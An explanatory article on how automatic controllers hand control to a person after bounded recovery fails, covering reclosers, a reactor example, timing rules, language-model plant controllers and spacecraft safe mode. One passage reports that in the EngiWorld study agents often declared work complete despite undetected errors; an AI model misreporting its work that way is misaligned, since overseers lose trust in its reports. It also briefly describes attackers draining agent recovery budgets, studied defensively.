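# Handing control to a person when automatic recovery fails

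## What is a human-mediated terminal state?

A human-mediated terminal state is a condition that an automatic control system enters after all its attempts to clear a fault have failed, and that only a person can end. The system stops trying and calls someone. Power engineers call such a state lockout. Designers of robots and software agents more often use the terms escalation or handoff. A handoff is the transfer of a decision or of control from the automation to a person.

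A controller is a device or program that measures a process and acts to keep it where it should be; a household thermostat is one. A fault is a defect or failure that normal control may not be able to cope with, such as a stuck valve or a sensor that reads wrong. A recovery attempt is anything the controller does on its own to clear the fault or work round it, for instance restarting a pump or switching to a spare. When designers limit those attempts in number, time or cost, the result is bounded recovery, and the limit is the recovery budget. A fallback is whatever takes over when normal automatic control fails: a simpler controller, a shutdown system or a person. Its purpose is to reach or keep a safe state, a condition of the plant or vehicle in which the hazard is under control. (The nearest term for automated cars is minimal risk condition, and engineers disagree about what qualifies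 as one.)

A state machine is a list of the conditions a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The system is in exactly one condition at a time.

### An everyday case

The automatic recloser, a circuit breaker that switches an overhead power line back on after a fault, is a simple example of a machine that hands control to a person when automatic recovery fails. Most faults on these lines pass quickly, such as a flashover in a storm or an animal touching a wire. ABB's *Distribution Automation Handbook Section 8.14 Automatic Reclosing* describes how the breaker opens, waits (0.2 to 2 seconds in fast schemes, 10 to 180 seconds in delayed ones) and closes again. If the fault has gone, power is restored without human intervention. If it persists, the breaker opens again and the cycle repeats up to a permitted number of attempts. After that, the breaker typically stays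 open, the unit locks out, and control room operators have to locate and isolate the fault.

PAC Basics' *How Do Reclosers Work?* reduces a recloser's operation to three states: reset, cycle and lockout. Schneider Electric's *Automatic Reclose Sequence* describes a controller that an engineer can set to lock out after one to four trips. If it is set to four, the device recloses after each of the first three trips and locks out on the fourth. It can then no longer close automatically, but a person can still close it on site or remotely.

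ABB's handbook also allows a timer to clear the lockout. With that setting nobody has to act, so the lockout is only a long pause and does not meet the definition. In another variant, the breaker stays closed after the last attempt has failed. The reclosing function then stays blocked and gives an alarm until someone opens the breaker by hand, and the faulty line is live in the meantime. The state is therefore terminal only for the automation, since the process it was controlling continues and may be getting worse.

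### The reactor

In a hypothetical chemical reactor, the reaction gives off heat, and water in a jacket around the vessel carries it away. The cooling fails at minute 0, but the reaction continues, and the temperature reaches the vessel's limit at minute 20. The 20 minutes is an assumed figure, but this type of reactor is a standard test case. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated version. A user can make its cooling valve stick nearly closed or add fouling that gradually reduces heat transfer.

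The example reactor has five states: normal, fault, recovering, waiting for operator, and shut down.

| From | To | What triggers the change |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fault | Coolant flow leaves its permitted range, or the temperature rises when it should be steady |
| Fault | Recovering | The controller finds a permitted action and has budget left to try it |
| Fault | Waiting for operator | The controller finds no permitted action |
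| Recovering | Normal | Flow and temperature return to range and stay there for a set period |
| Recovering | Waiting for operator | The recovery budget runs out, or no permitted action remains |
| Waiting for operator | Recovering | The operator authorises another attempt |
| Waiting for operator | Normal | The operator clears the fault and returns the plant to automatic control |
| Waiting for operator | Shut down | The operator orders a shutdown |
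| Any running state | Shut down | The temperature reaches its limit and a separate shutdown system acts |
| Shut down | Normal | A person restarts the plant |

Without the set period before a return to normal, a pump that kept restarting, running for ten seconds and tripping again would renew the controller's retry budget each time, and the controller would never call anyone. Reclosers have the same protection. On the Schneider device, an engineer sets a timer of between 3 and 180 seconds, and a trip before the timer runs out counts as the next trip in the existing sequence.

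Under the definition, only a person can decide to resume automatic running. The row that begins "any running state" is an awkward case because it lets the shutdown system take the plant out of the waiting state without a person, though only by ending the process. Neither the shutdown system nor the recovery controller can return the plant to automatic running.

The state diagram should include fault and waiting as ordinary states from the start. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), a proposal for governing robots while they run, also models failure as an expected state transition and permits responses including a retry with a bounded budget, a return to an earlier safe state, a request for human approval, and termination. In process control, the monitoring program in *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) sets the plant's state to "FAULT" when it detects a fault. Recovery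 is then a search for a path through the state machine from the faulty state to an acceptable operating state. The paper's smaller test plant, which fills three tanks and empties them into a fourth, has eight states in normal operation.

### Shutdown, takeover and waiting

It is easy to confuse a human-mediated terminal state with two other things that can happen when automatic control fails.

In an automatic shutdown, the equipment detects that a limit has been reached and stops the process without human help. A person may learn of it only afterwards. A takeover request requires a person to start steering or flying immediately, because the automation is about to stop controlling a process that cannot be left alone. In the waiting state, a person decides whether to try again, repair something, run at a lower rate, or shut down. The automation may keep the plant steady in the meantime, but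 it is no longer authorized to try new remedies.

Which of the three suits a process depends largely on how fast things go wrong and whether stopping is safe. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) offers a still-useful classification. Where shutdown is simple and inexpensive, the machine should do it automatically. Where a failure develops within a few seconds, as in a pressurised-water nuclear reactor, the response must be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot build such a response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Manual shutdown is usable when the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. The hard cases are processes that cannot simply stop, such as an aircraft in flight, so a person or machine must stabilise them.

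A waiting state makes sense for the example reactor because its 20 minutes give a person time to think. The reactor also has an automatic shutdown as a backup, but the operator is still involved, mostly because a shutdown is costly. In the tutorial by Vyas and colleagues, the operator's task is to bring the plant to a safe operating mode without triggering a shutdown.

Published designs often blur these distinctions. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025), a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) proposes control moves, and a simulation and a set of checks test each one. When the permitted number of rounds runs out, control goes to "a conservative fallback policy or a human operator", which the paper says ensures plant stability. A fallback policy can act at once, but an operator who has just heard the alarm cannot, and the paper does not specify whether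 the operator takes over the controls or is asked to make a decision. In the same group's two 2026 papers, control goes instead to an engineered safety system (a shutdown or a simpler controller), with no person involved at that step. This is part of a human-mediated terminal state only if a person must then authorise the return to normal running.

*RegenHarness* (2026), a control framework for robots, responds to an unsafe action by stopping the robot safely and then handing control to a person, so the robot is already still when the person takes over. A reactor that is still generating heat has no equivalent stopped state.

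### Why designers limit the attempts

Time is the plainest reason. In the example reactor, the controller and the operator share the same 20 minutes, so every minute the controller spends on a failed restart is one the operator loses. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about office software, where waiting to learn the result of one uncertain step can use up the time that another step needs.

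Whether to retry also depends on whether another attempt is likely to work. Megger's *Auto-recloser whys and wherefores* notes that a recloser could in theory keep trying forever, but that this would be pointless because a line fault lasting more than a few seconds is probably permanent. The simulations in *From Detection to Action* had a similar result. When a check rejected a language model's plan, the program sent the model a description of the error and requested a new plan. Of the two small models tested, GPT-4.1-mini needed no corrections. For the weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, retrying fixed every run that needed correcting when the fault was a pump failure, a leak or a clogged line. It fixed only 44% of such runs with a weakened pump, because the model kept switching on the main pump along with the right equipment, and 33% with a faulty sensor. The paper attributes the failures to systematic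 errors. With only ten simulated runs per fault, the percentages deserve little weight, but as one would expect, retries helped much less when the cause of the failure persisted than when it was temporary.

Recovery attempts can also do harm. Reclosing onto a line that is still faulty stresses it again, both electrically and mechanically. Hataway and Mattson, engineers at a maker of protection equipment, describe recloser logic that locks out early when it detects conductor slap, which is wires swinging into one another. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) note in *Physical AI* that a robot's failed attempt may damage an object or leave the robot in a position from which it cannot continue its original plan. If a software request to create an invoice times out, the program cannot determine whether the invoice exists, and Zhu and colleagues point out that repeating the whole job may duplicate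 irreversible effects. *RegenHarness* deals with part of this problem by counting every attempt against two budgets, one for the particular action and one for recovery as a whole. Its records also let a designer forbid repeating a failed action without new evidence. Once the budget is used up, the system must escalate or terminate.

The last reason is that a persistent controller can hide a problem. Bainbridge wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by correcting for it, so that no trend appears until it is beyond control. Fouling in the tutorial's simulated reactor is an example. As the jacket transfers less heat, the controller opens the cooling valve further, which keeps the temperature near its target. Someone watching only the temperature would see nothing wrong until the valve was fully open and the controller could no longer hold the temperature. Bainbridge was describing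 ordinary regulation, not repeated recovery, but restarting a pump automatically every few hours when it trips, without telling anyone, hides a failure just as well.

### Why they call a person

In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues describe conventional fault-tolerant control (control that keeps a plant safe despite a fault) as certified and predictable for faults that designers anticipated, but say that no predefined recovery exists for other faults. In those cases, operators work out a response from the alarms, piping diagrams, procedures and trends. Their language-model planner is an attempt to take over some of that work, with every proposal checked before it reaches the plant. If it succeeds, fewer faults will reach the operator. Some would still need a person because the remedy is physical, such as repairing a broken wire, which reclosing a circuit breaker cannot do.

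Zhu and colleagues give their software a handoff action that calls an operator, but they count it separately from completing the task because it uses up resources and by definition leaves the goal unmet. They add that the operator may not answer before the deadline.

Even an operator who does answer will be in a poor position, which is the subject of Bainbridge's paper. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator the tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate. These tend to be the hardest tasks, and with good automation they are also the rarest, so the operator gets little practice at them. Bounded recovery narrows the operator's cases further, because by the time the reactor's controller calls, every remedy available to it has failed or been ruled out.

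Bainbridge argued that an experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may now perform like an inexperienced operator. Operators usually take over when something is wrong and unusual actions are needed, so they then need more skill and a lighter workload than average. Practice on a simulator helps, but nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which operators rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

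She inferred that fading skill leads to bad takeovers from other people's studies of process operators and of attention, and ran no experiment of her own. She allowed for an exception where alarms come often through the day, because operators there stay in practice.

Written procedures do not solve this problem, because they cannot cover every possibility either. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies the same criticism to human factors, the discipline that studies people at work. It argues that the discipline tends to treat variability in human performance as a liability to remove or control, although few of its own remedies would work without that variability.

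According to the 1983 paper, operators who controlled a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator whom the controller calls after its last failed attempt has no such period, and the reactor had only 20 minutes to begin with.

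## When should the machine stop trying and call a person?

A designer can find the latest moment for calling the operator by working backwards from the hazard. In the example reactor, the temperature reaches the vessel's limit at minute 20. Anything the operator does, such as opening a spare cooling line or cutting the feed, takes time to work because the vessel and its contents store heat. If the plant needs 5 minutes to respond, the operator must act by minute 15. If the operator needs 10 minutes to reach the panel, work out what has happened and act, the controller must call by minute 5. Detecting the fault takes the first minute, which leaves the controller 4 minutes, enough for six recovery attempts of 40 seconds each.

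### The timing rule

The same reasoning gives a general rule:

detection time + (attempts × time per attempt) + human response time + plant response time ≤ time to the hazard

For the reactor, the left side is 1 + 4 + 10 + 5 = 20 minutes. All five figures are assumptions. The operator's time budget is the 10 minutes between the call and the last useful action.

The time the operator needs is the largest term, and small errors in estimating it matter because each extra minute leaves time for one and a half fewer recovery attempts. The controller can make three attempts if the operator needs 12 minutes but none if the operator needs 14. If the operator needs longer than that, the controller can't rely on the operator as the fallback, even if it calls as soon as it detects the fault.

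The sum also has no margin, so it works only if every figure in it is a worst case. Averages are a poor substitute, especially for the time each attempt takes. Vyas and Mercangöz timed a language model that controlled two small laboratory heaters. Its 53 decisions took an average of 34 seconds each, but they ranged from 11 to 73 seconds. At 73 seconds each, only three attempts fit into the reactor's 4 minutes.

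In a simulated version of the same rig, decisions averaged 12 seconds, though one took 93. The paper attributes most of the difference to the physical heaters, which kept changing temperature while the model was computing. New readings then conflicted with the model's predictions, so it needed more rounds of correction. The simulation paused while the model computed. A designer who times attempts in a simulation that pauses this way will probably allow too many.

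The length of an attempt also includes the wait to see whether it worked. A pump restarts in seconds, but coolant flow and temperature take longer to respond. If the pump runs for two minutes and trips again, the attempt has taken two minutes.

The time to the hazard starts when the fault occurs, so late detection leaves less time to respond. Detecting a sudden loss of coolant flow could plausibly take one minute. The controller compensates for fouling by opening the cooling valve, which hides the problem, so a temperature alarm would come when little time is left. An alarm on valve position would come earlier.

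The terms are added together only because the steps happen one after another. A controller could instead alert the operator at minute 1 and keep trying while the operator gets ready. The operator's 10 minutes would then overlap with the attempts, and the controller could continue well past minute 5. But the operator would be called for every fault, including those that one restart would have cleared, and would be diagnosing a plant that the controller was still changing. As a compromise, the controller could try once or twice, then alert the operator and keep trying.

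### Bounded-time recovery

Research on fault-tolerant computing has a stricter version of the same idea, called bounded-time recovery. After a fault, a control system may produce wrong outputs for a fixed maximum period, after which its outputs must be correct again. The older alternative, masking, runs at least three computers in parallel so that the healthy ones outvote a faulty one and no wrong output reaches the plant.

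Bounded-time recovery can use less hardware because physical processes have inertia. If a faulty computer closes a reactor's cooling valve for five seconds, the temperature barely changes. The designer starts with how long the plant can tolerate bad control, then builds detection, diagnosis and switch-over so that their worst-case times add up to less than that. If a second fault can occur just as the system recovers from the first, the plant may go through two periods of bad control in a row, so each recovery can take only half of the tolerable time.

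A limit on attempts is a weaker guarantee because it fixes when the controller stops trying, but not when the plant will be back under control. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas and colleagues pass control to a safety system if no valid plan is found within a set time. The total time to regain control is then at most that limit plus the safety system's worst-case time. An engineer can calculate a worst case for a shutdown valve, but not for a person, who may be away from the desk or misread the display. Calling the operator by minute 5 makes a good outcome more likely, but only the automatic shutdown can put a firm limit on the reactor's temperature.

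### Independent and repeated failures

The timing rule gives the maximum number of recovery attempts that the reactor allows time for. Whether further attempts are worth making depends on why the earlier ones failed.

Suppose each restart of a tripped pump has a 50% chance of working, independently of the others. Three in a row then fail 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), so three attempts succeed 87.5% of the time and six succeed 98% of the time. Now suppose instead that half of all trips come from a brief dip in voltage, which a restart always clears, and half from a seized bearing, which a restart never clears. The success rate is then 50% whether the machine makes up to one, three or six attempts.

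Most equipment is probably somewhere in between. If a restart can clear two-thirds of trips, with a 75% chance on each attempt, and can never clear the rest, the first attempt again succeeds 50% of the time. If it fails, the second has a 25% chance, and if that fails too, the third has about an 8% chance, because each failure makes it more likely that restarting cannot clear the fault.

### How the language-model controllers retry

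The plant controllers of Vyas, Mercangöz and colleagues are a useful test of when to stop retrying and call a person, because they retry in a fixed five-step loop and the papers report how often retrying worked.

1. A monitoring program compares measurements with their normal ranges and reports a fault. In the 2026 version this is conventional software, not a language model.
2. A language model receives the state of the plant, the fault, the relevant plant knowledge and the reasons for any earlier rejections. It proposes a remedy.
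3. A simulation applies the proposal to a model of the faulty plant.
4. A set of rules checks the result. In the 2026 version they cover operating limits, interlocks (built-in blocks on dangerous combinations of actions) and the time to recover.
5. If the proposal passes, the program applies it. If it fails, the program adds the reason to the next prompt and returns to step 2. When the budget runs out, control goes to a fallback or, in the 2025 design, possibly to an operator.

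A rejected proposal takes time but does no damage, because it never reaches the plant. Restarting a real pump or reclosing a real power line can do damage. However, as Vyas and colleagues acknowledge, the simulation can only test remedies for faults that someone has already modelled. The check in step 4 may therefore be worth little when a fault is new, which is when an operator is most needed.

The simulation is also necessary because language models can be poor at predicting physical behaviour. In one example from the heater experiment, a model's temperature forecast was off by 0.1 degrees after 3 seconds and 3.3 degrees after 30, because the model used one large step to solve an equation that needs many small ones.

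### The 2025 test

Vyas and Mercangöz first tried the loop by giving a language model a list of states and the permitted moves between them, and asking it to find a route from a faulty state to a normal one. The state machines were random, with 4 to 25 states. The paper's abstract gives a total of 180 machines, but its tables list ten sizes with 20 machines each, which makes 200. After its first proposal, a model could have up to five reprompts to correct its answer.

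GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found a valid route every time, but Llama 3.2, a much smaller open model, did not. On the largest machines, its first proposal was valid 25% of the time, and five reprompts raised that only to 30%. Six independent attempts, each with a 25% chance of success, would have produced a valid route 82% of the time. The new prompts told the models to avoid routes they had already tried, but most reprompts produced those routes again.

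An ordinary graph-search program solves this kind of problem quickly and without error, so the test shows little about whether a plant needs a language model. It is better evidence about whether retrying helps, and retrying hardly helped the weakest model on the hardest problems.

The paper's design includes a handover to a fallback or an operator, but neither experiment used it. In the route experiment, the program kept the most recent route after the last reprompt, even if that route was invalid. In the heater experiment, it applied the best action available.

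### The 2026 tests

Vyas and colleagues then simulated specific faults in two plants, the small mixing plant and a reactor much like the one in the running example. They ran each fault ten times with each of two models. The table shows how many runs succeeded in each set of ten.

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing: pump failure | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing: weakened pump | 10 | 5 |
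| Mixing: clogged line | 10 | 10 |
| Mixing: faulty sensor | 10 | 6 |
| Mixing: leak | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: fouling | 8 | 9 |
| Reactor: weakened pump | 10 | 10 |
| Reactor: cooling valve stuck nearly closed | 10 | 4 |

For the mixing plant, the paper reports totals of 60 out of 60 and 51 out of 60, although five faults with ten runs each make 50. The other ten are probably the fault-free baseline runs for each model. The totals fit if all ten succeeded, but the paper does not report this, and its reactor totals exclude baseline runs. Counting only runs with a fault, GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 41 of 50, or 82%, instead of the reported 85%.

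GPT-4o-mini's two low recovery rates on the mixing plant were 44% with the weakened pump and 33% with the faulty sensor, which appear to be 4 of 9 and 2 of 6 runs. In the failed runs with the weakened pump, the model picked the right route but used the main pump needlessly. With the faulty sensor, it operated the bypass correctly but should not have chosen that route, because the main line still worked. Better instructions about which pumps to use might prevent the first error but would not prevent the second.

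On the reactor, a run counted as a success only if the program applied a validated proposal within five reprompts. If a fixed fallback policy took over, the run counted as a failure, even though the plant might have kept running. With the stuck cooling valve, GPT-4o-mini failed in six runs despite reprompting. GPT-4.1-mini also typically needed correcting, about twice per run, but it succeeded in all ten. Both models faced the same fault and the same reprompt limit, so the repeated failures depended on the model as much as on the plant. This suggests, though nobody tested it here, that switching to a different model or method after a repeated failure would help more than asking the same one again.

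The paper's explanation is that reprompting cannot help a model that has not identified which component failed. It keeps proposing fixes that sound plausible but do not apply.

The recovery rates for the reactor are less reliable than the success counts. With fouling, GPT-4.1-mini failed in two runs, and the paper reports that 43% of reprompted runs succeeded. No whole number of successes with two failures gives 43%.

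A whole reactor run, including reprompts, took about 43 to 52 seconds on average. The loop could therefore run about four times in the example reactor's 4 minutes, so speed was not the main obstacle. According to the paper, such delays are acceptable for slow supervisory decisions, but the method is unsuitable where a process needs a response within milliseconds.

OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in July 2024 and GPT-4.1-mini in April 2025. Both models are now old and were deliberately small and cheap, so their success rates are a poor guide to what a current model would achieve. The difference between random and repeated errors should still apply to newer models, because it does not depend on how often a model is right the first time.

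### When to call before the budget runs out

Even with time for six attempts, it may be better to call the operator after two. A simple model shows why.

Suppose the operator has a 90% chance of saving the situation if called now and an 88% chance if called 40 seconds later. The controller can call at once, or spend those 40 seconds on one more attempt and call if it fails. If the attempt has a probability p of working, trying first gives a total chance of p + (1 − p) × 0.88. This is better than calling at once only if p is more than about 17%.

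In the mixed case described earlier, successive attempts had chances of success of 50%, 25% and 8%. Only the first two are worth making, so the controller should call a person after the second failure, with more than half of its 4 minutes left.

As the deadline approaches, an automatic attempt needs a higher chance of success to be worth making. If the attempt would take 40 seconds and that delay would cut the operator's chance of success from 90% to 60%, the attempt must have at least a 75% chance of working.

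These probabilities are invented, and real ones would be hard to obtain, especially those for the operator. The model also leaves out the harm a failed attempt can do, which is a reason to call sooner, and the interruption to the person's other work, which is a reason to call later. Still, it shows that a designer needs to estimate the chance that the next attempt will work given what has already failed, and how much the delay will disadvantage the person who takes over.

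### Four kinds of limit

Designers can set the recovery budget in several ways. The settings below are examples for the reactor.

| Limit | Example setting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attempts | Six restarts | Slow attempts overrun the deadline |
| Elapsed time | Four minutes after detection | A useless attempt can repeat until time runs out |
| Repeated failure type | The same check fails twice | A fault that shows up differently each time escapes it |
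| Shared pool | Ten attempts a day for all cooling faults | Minor faults can use up what a serious one needs |

Only the time limit enforces the timing rule directly, so a plant with a deadline needs one whatever else it uses. The controller should also check the remaining time before each attempt, so that it doesn't start a 40-second attempt with 30 seconds left. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to the cost of running software agents, which are programs in which a language model carries out a task by using other software. The system it describes reserves the maximum possible cost of each call to the model before making it, and blocks the call if the budget cannot cover that amount.

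A limit on attempts is easy to understand and audit, but someone has to define what counts as an attempt. In *RegenHarness*, changing the camera view, switching control methods and replanning all use up budget, just as a retry does. Without such a rule, a robot could replan indefinitely and never reach its retry limit. Chen and colleagues close a similar loophole by not giving a new budget to a task that restarts or reappears under a new name.

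The number of turns an agent takes can also depend on how it operates the software, not only on how hard the task is. *EngiWorld* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional engineering software, found that agents using screenshots, mouse and keyboard took far more turns than agents doing equivalent work with a script. The same turn limit was therefore much tighter for the agents using screenshots.

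In their tutorial, Vyas and colleagues recommend limiting reprompts by repeated category of failure instead of by raw count. They did not test the idea, but it fits their group's results, since a second identical rejection is a sign of a systematic error. Rejection messages must be detailed enough to identify the category, such as "coolant valve already fully open" rather than just "plan rejected". The tutorial also recommends setting the number of reprompts according to how long each check takes. Looking up whether a move is permitted is almost instant, which leaves time for many proposals. Simulating how the plant would respond is slow, so there is time for only a few.

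If all recovery attempts draw on one shared retry budget, and success does not refill it, a fault that keeps coming back will eventually force the controller to call a person. The reactor's controller instead renews its budget once the plant has run normally for a set period. If a pump trips every hour, the controller could renew the budget between trips each time and never call anyone.

Chen and colleagues built a recovery pool to stop attackers from draining an agent's budget by provoking repeated failures. At the start of a job, the system reserves a fixed share of the total budget for recovery and sets a limit on recovery attempts for the whole job. Every attempt counts toward the limit, whether or not it works. If the same error keeps recurring, the system needs new evidence before it may try again.

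They tested it on simulated customer-service tasks for airlines, shops, telephone companies and banks, under three kinds of attack. Agents completed 55% to 64% of the tasks with recovery on, compared with 21% to 31% with it off. Recovery used less than 40% of the pool under each kind of attack. It rescued 59% of the interrupted steps it took on when the attack was repeated tool errors, compared with 77% and 81% under the other two attacks. These were office tasks, and a job that exhausted its pool ended without a call to a person. The results support having a separate pool for recovery but don't show how large a plant's pool should be.

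### Engineering agents and the turn limit

In *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that handed over to people. The agent planned changes to engineering designs. A set of rules blocked unsafe steps, and the agent received the reason for each block. The agent had six turns to finish each task. The researchers ran each of 24 task templates three times, for a total of 72 episodes. A third of the templates were normal, a third had ambiguous requirements, and in the rest the conditions changed during the work. The tools were scripted, so no real design software ran.

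The agent completed 54 episodes. The other 18 reached the six-turn limit and went to a person. Of those 18, 11 were ambiguous tasks, 7 had changing conditions, and none were normal tasks.

A low number of handoffs is not necessarily good. Under looser rules, the same language model completed 52 episodes and passed only 4 to people, but the other 16 ended with the system accepting an unsafe change. Under the strict rules, the system accepted no unsafe changes, by the study's own definition of unsafe. A scripted agent needed only 3 handoffs under the strict rules, so most of the model's 18 probably reflect its weaknesses rather than tasks that required a person.

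In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues stopped the agent on its first turn and gave it a specific reason. In 14 of 16 runs under the strict rules, the agent supplied the missing evidence and finished within two turns. The other two runs involved a problem the agent could not solve by itself, and both went to a person. The sample is small, but the result supports setting limits by type of failure, so that a controller that can recognise such a problem calls a person without using up the remaining turns.

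Another batch ran real design and meshing software. With its extended reasoning mode off, the model completed 42 of 48 tasks, and all six failures reached the turn limit. With the mode on, it completed 7 of 48. In 37 of the 41 failures, the model produced reasoning but no action the program could carry out, and in many of its calls it used the whole output allowance on reasoning. These results show that a budget can run out before the controller has made a single usable attempt, but they are not a fair test of the reasoning mode because the two batches also differed in how they shared computing time.

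None of these limits helps when a controller wrongly reports success. In 94% of the failures in *EngiWorld*, the agent either declared the work complete despite undetected errors or ran out of turns. Some of the agents used models, such as Claude Opus 5, that were much newer than those in the plant tests. A turn limit would trigger a call for help only when the agent ran out of turns. Wang and colleagues found an undetected error in a bracket that the system had accepted. The design software's own records showed a mounting hole centred 120.5 mm along a plate about 120 mm long.

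Evidence of success therefore has to come from a source other than the controller's own report. In *RegenHarness*, the component that checks a step does not receive the planner's report that the step succeeded. In the reactor, a command to open the valve counts as successful only once the coolant flow and temperature show that it worked.

### Tests that stop at the handoff

Wang and colleagues did not evaluate how people handled the 18 episodes they received. The agent and its human backup together could therefore have completed anywhere from 75% of tasks, if people resolved none of those episodes, to 100%, if they resolved all of them.

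The plant-control tests did not include handover to a person either. Nobody took over in the 2025 experiments. In the 2026 reactor test a fallback policy took over, and the run was counted as a failure regardless of how the plant fared afterwards. These studies can supply the time per attempt for the timing rule, but not how long detection takes, how long a person takes to respond (the largest term in the reactor example), or how quickly a plant recovers once a person acts.

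This also makes it risky to rank controllers by how many faults they clear on their own. One that clears 90% of faults but leaves the operator two minutes for the rest may be more dangerous than one that clears 70% and leaves ten minutes. A designer can't fill the gap by giving people the same tasks from the beginning, because someone who takes over after six failed turns gets a harder version of the task, with less time left and perhaps some half-finished changes to undo.

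## What should the machine do while it waits?

In the example reactor, the controller calls the operator at minute 5, and the operator needs 10 minutes to respond. The controller has run out of remedies, but something has to control the plant until then. A designer has to decide in advance what the controller will do while it waits, and the decision can change how much time the operator has.

Suppose the temperature starts 60 degrees below the vessel's limit and rises by 3 degrees a minute, which gives the 20 minutes assumed so far. If the controller leaves every valve where it is, the deadline stays at minute 20. Suppose instead that it cuts the feed at minute 5, and the temperature then rises by only 1 degree a minute. The remaining 45 degrees last 45 minutes, so the deadline moves to minute 50. The plant still needs 5 minutes to respond, so from minute 5 the operator has 40 minutes to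 act instead of 10. These figures are invented, and many reactions speed up as they get hotter, so a designer would need a better model than a straight line.

The controller could also cut the feed as soon as it detects the fault, at minute 1, before trying to restart the pump. That would move the deadline to minute 58 and leave time for many more attempts. But it would reduce production every time, even when one restart would have cleared the fault in 40 seconds.

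### Stop, hold, slow down or simplify

| Choice | In the reactor | When it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Close the feed and shut down | The hazard ends, or at least stops growing, when the process stops |
| Hold | Leave every valve and pump as it is | The plant is steady and will stay steady without adjustment |
| Reduced mode | Run with a third of the feed | The equipment that still works can carry the smaller load |
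| Simpler controller | Open the cooling valve fully above a set temperature | The simple rule does not depend on the failed part |

Holding is a bad choice when the reactor has lost its cooling, because heat keeps building up. It makes more sense when the fault is in the controller's computer and the plant was running steadily.

Stopping works only if the machine can stop safely. A pump that moves water between two storage tanks can usually sit idle for a week without harm, but stopping a pump that cools a reactor creates a hazard. A car can stop within seconds, but the traffic around it keeps moving, so whether it is safe depends on where it stops. The nearest equivalent for an aircraft in flight is to fly steadily under a simpler controller, which it can do only until it runs out of fuel.

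### Tests of a good waiting state

The controller must be able to reach the waiting state from every fault, including faults in the equipment it would normally use to get there. For example, the robotaxi company Cruise (2024) included its scale of "degraded states" in a report on a 2023 crash. The scale matches the fallback to what the car can still do.

| State | What has failed | What the car does |
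|---|---|---|
| DS1 | Something minor that needs servicing | Carries on for the rest of the shift |
| DS2 | Part of a safety system, to a tolerable degree | Finishes the trip, under tighter limits if needed, and returns to base |
| DS3 | Enough to put normal driving at risk | Pulls over to a safe place at the side of the road |
| DS4 | Part of the main driving system | Slows gradually on the backup system while steering clear of places such as intersections |
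| DS5 | The whole main driving system | Stops quickly in its lane |

Each successive fallback requires less working equipment but may leave the car in a worse place. A design that offered only the roadside stop would have no fallback for a DS5 failure.

The waiting state must also be stable without the failed part. If a reactor's temperature sensor has failed, switching to a simpler controller that reads the same sensor won't help.

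The machine should use little power, fuel, coolant or anything else in limited supply while it waits. If a reactor depends on emergency cooling water that will run out in 30 minutes, it can wait only 30 minutes, even if its temperature looks steady.

The person has to be able to see that the machine is waiting, and the fouling example showed that a steady temperature is not enough to indicate this.

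Finally, the waiting state needs its own time limit and a next step the machine can take without a person. If the reactor's operator has not answered within that limit, the controller should begin an orderly shutdown instead of letting the temperature climb until the emergency system acts.

### Spacecraft safe mode

A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, and ground controllers often listen only at scheduled times. A spacecraft there may have to survive a fault for hours or days without help, so engineers give it a safe mode. When the onboard software cannot clear a fault, it typically switches off instruments and other nonessential equipment, turns the solar panels towards the Sun and an antenna towards Earth, and waits for commands. Many spacecraft also carry a timer that switches to a backup radio if no command arrives for several days.

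Mars Global Surveyor shows how this design can fail, even though it appears to pass all the tests. NASA lost contact with the orbiter in November 2006, after ten years of operation. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), a preliminary report by an internal review board, attributes the loss to a mistake made months earlier.

The orbiter had two redundant control systems that were meant to hold identical settings. In September 2005, operators updated the angle of the main antenna for contingency mode, the orbiter's version of safe mode. They updated the two systems at different times and entered the angle with slightly different precision. The difference was too small to matter, but a later check of the computer's memory revealed it. In June 2006, the team sent a correction to the wrong memory addresses, which disabled the limits on how far the solar arrays could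 turn and corrupted the antenna's direction for contingency mode.

On November 2, a command to move the solar arrays drove one of them against its mechanical stop. The fault-protection software treated this as a stuck joint and put the orbiter into contingency mode, in an orientation that exposed one of its two batteries to direct sunlight. The battery overheated, and the power software misread the heat as overcharging and ended charging too early on every orbit. The other battery could not carry the whole load, and both probably ran flat within 12 hours.

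Meanwhile, the antenna pointed away from Earth, although the orbiter itself was facing the right way to communicate. During a 13-minute contact on November 2, data from the orbiter had shown a stuck array drive and an automatic switch to the backup, but no sign of immediate danger. At the next contact, about two hours later, the main receivers on Earth picked up no normal signal, so controllers could not know that a battery was overheating. With a working antenna, they might have had several hours to change the orbiter's orientation.

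NASA never recovered the spacecraft, so this account is an inference from its last data and the commands sent to it. The board concluded that the team had followed its procedures and that the procedures were inadequate. It also criticised the design, because the fault protection had turned the orbiter to an orientation that overheated one of its batteries. According to the engineering magazine Electronic Design, the programmed safety response did not check for that danger. *NASA: Faulty Software Doomed Mars Spacecraft*, a Space.com article, reports that the board advised other missions to look for overheating risks in their contingency modes.

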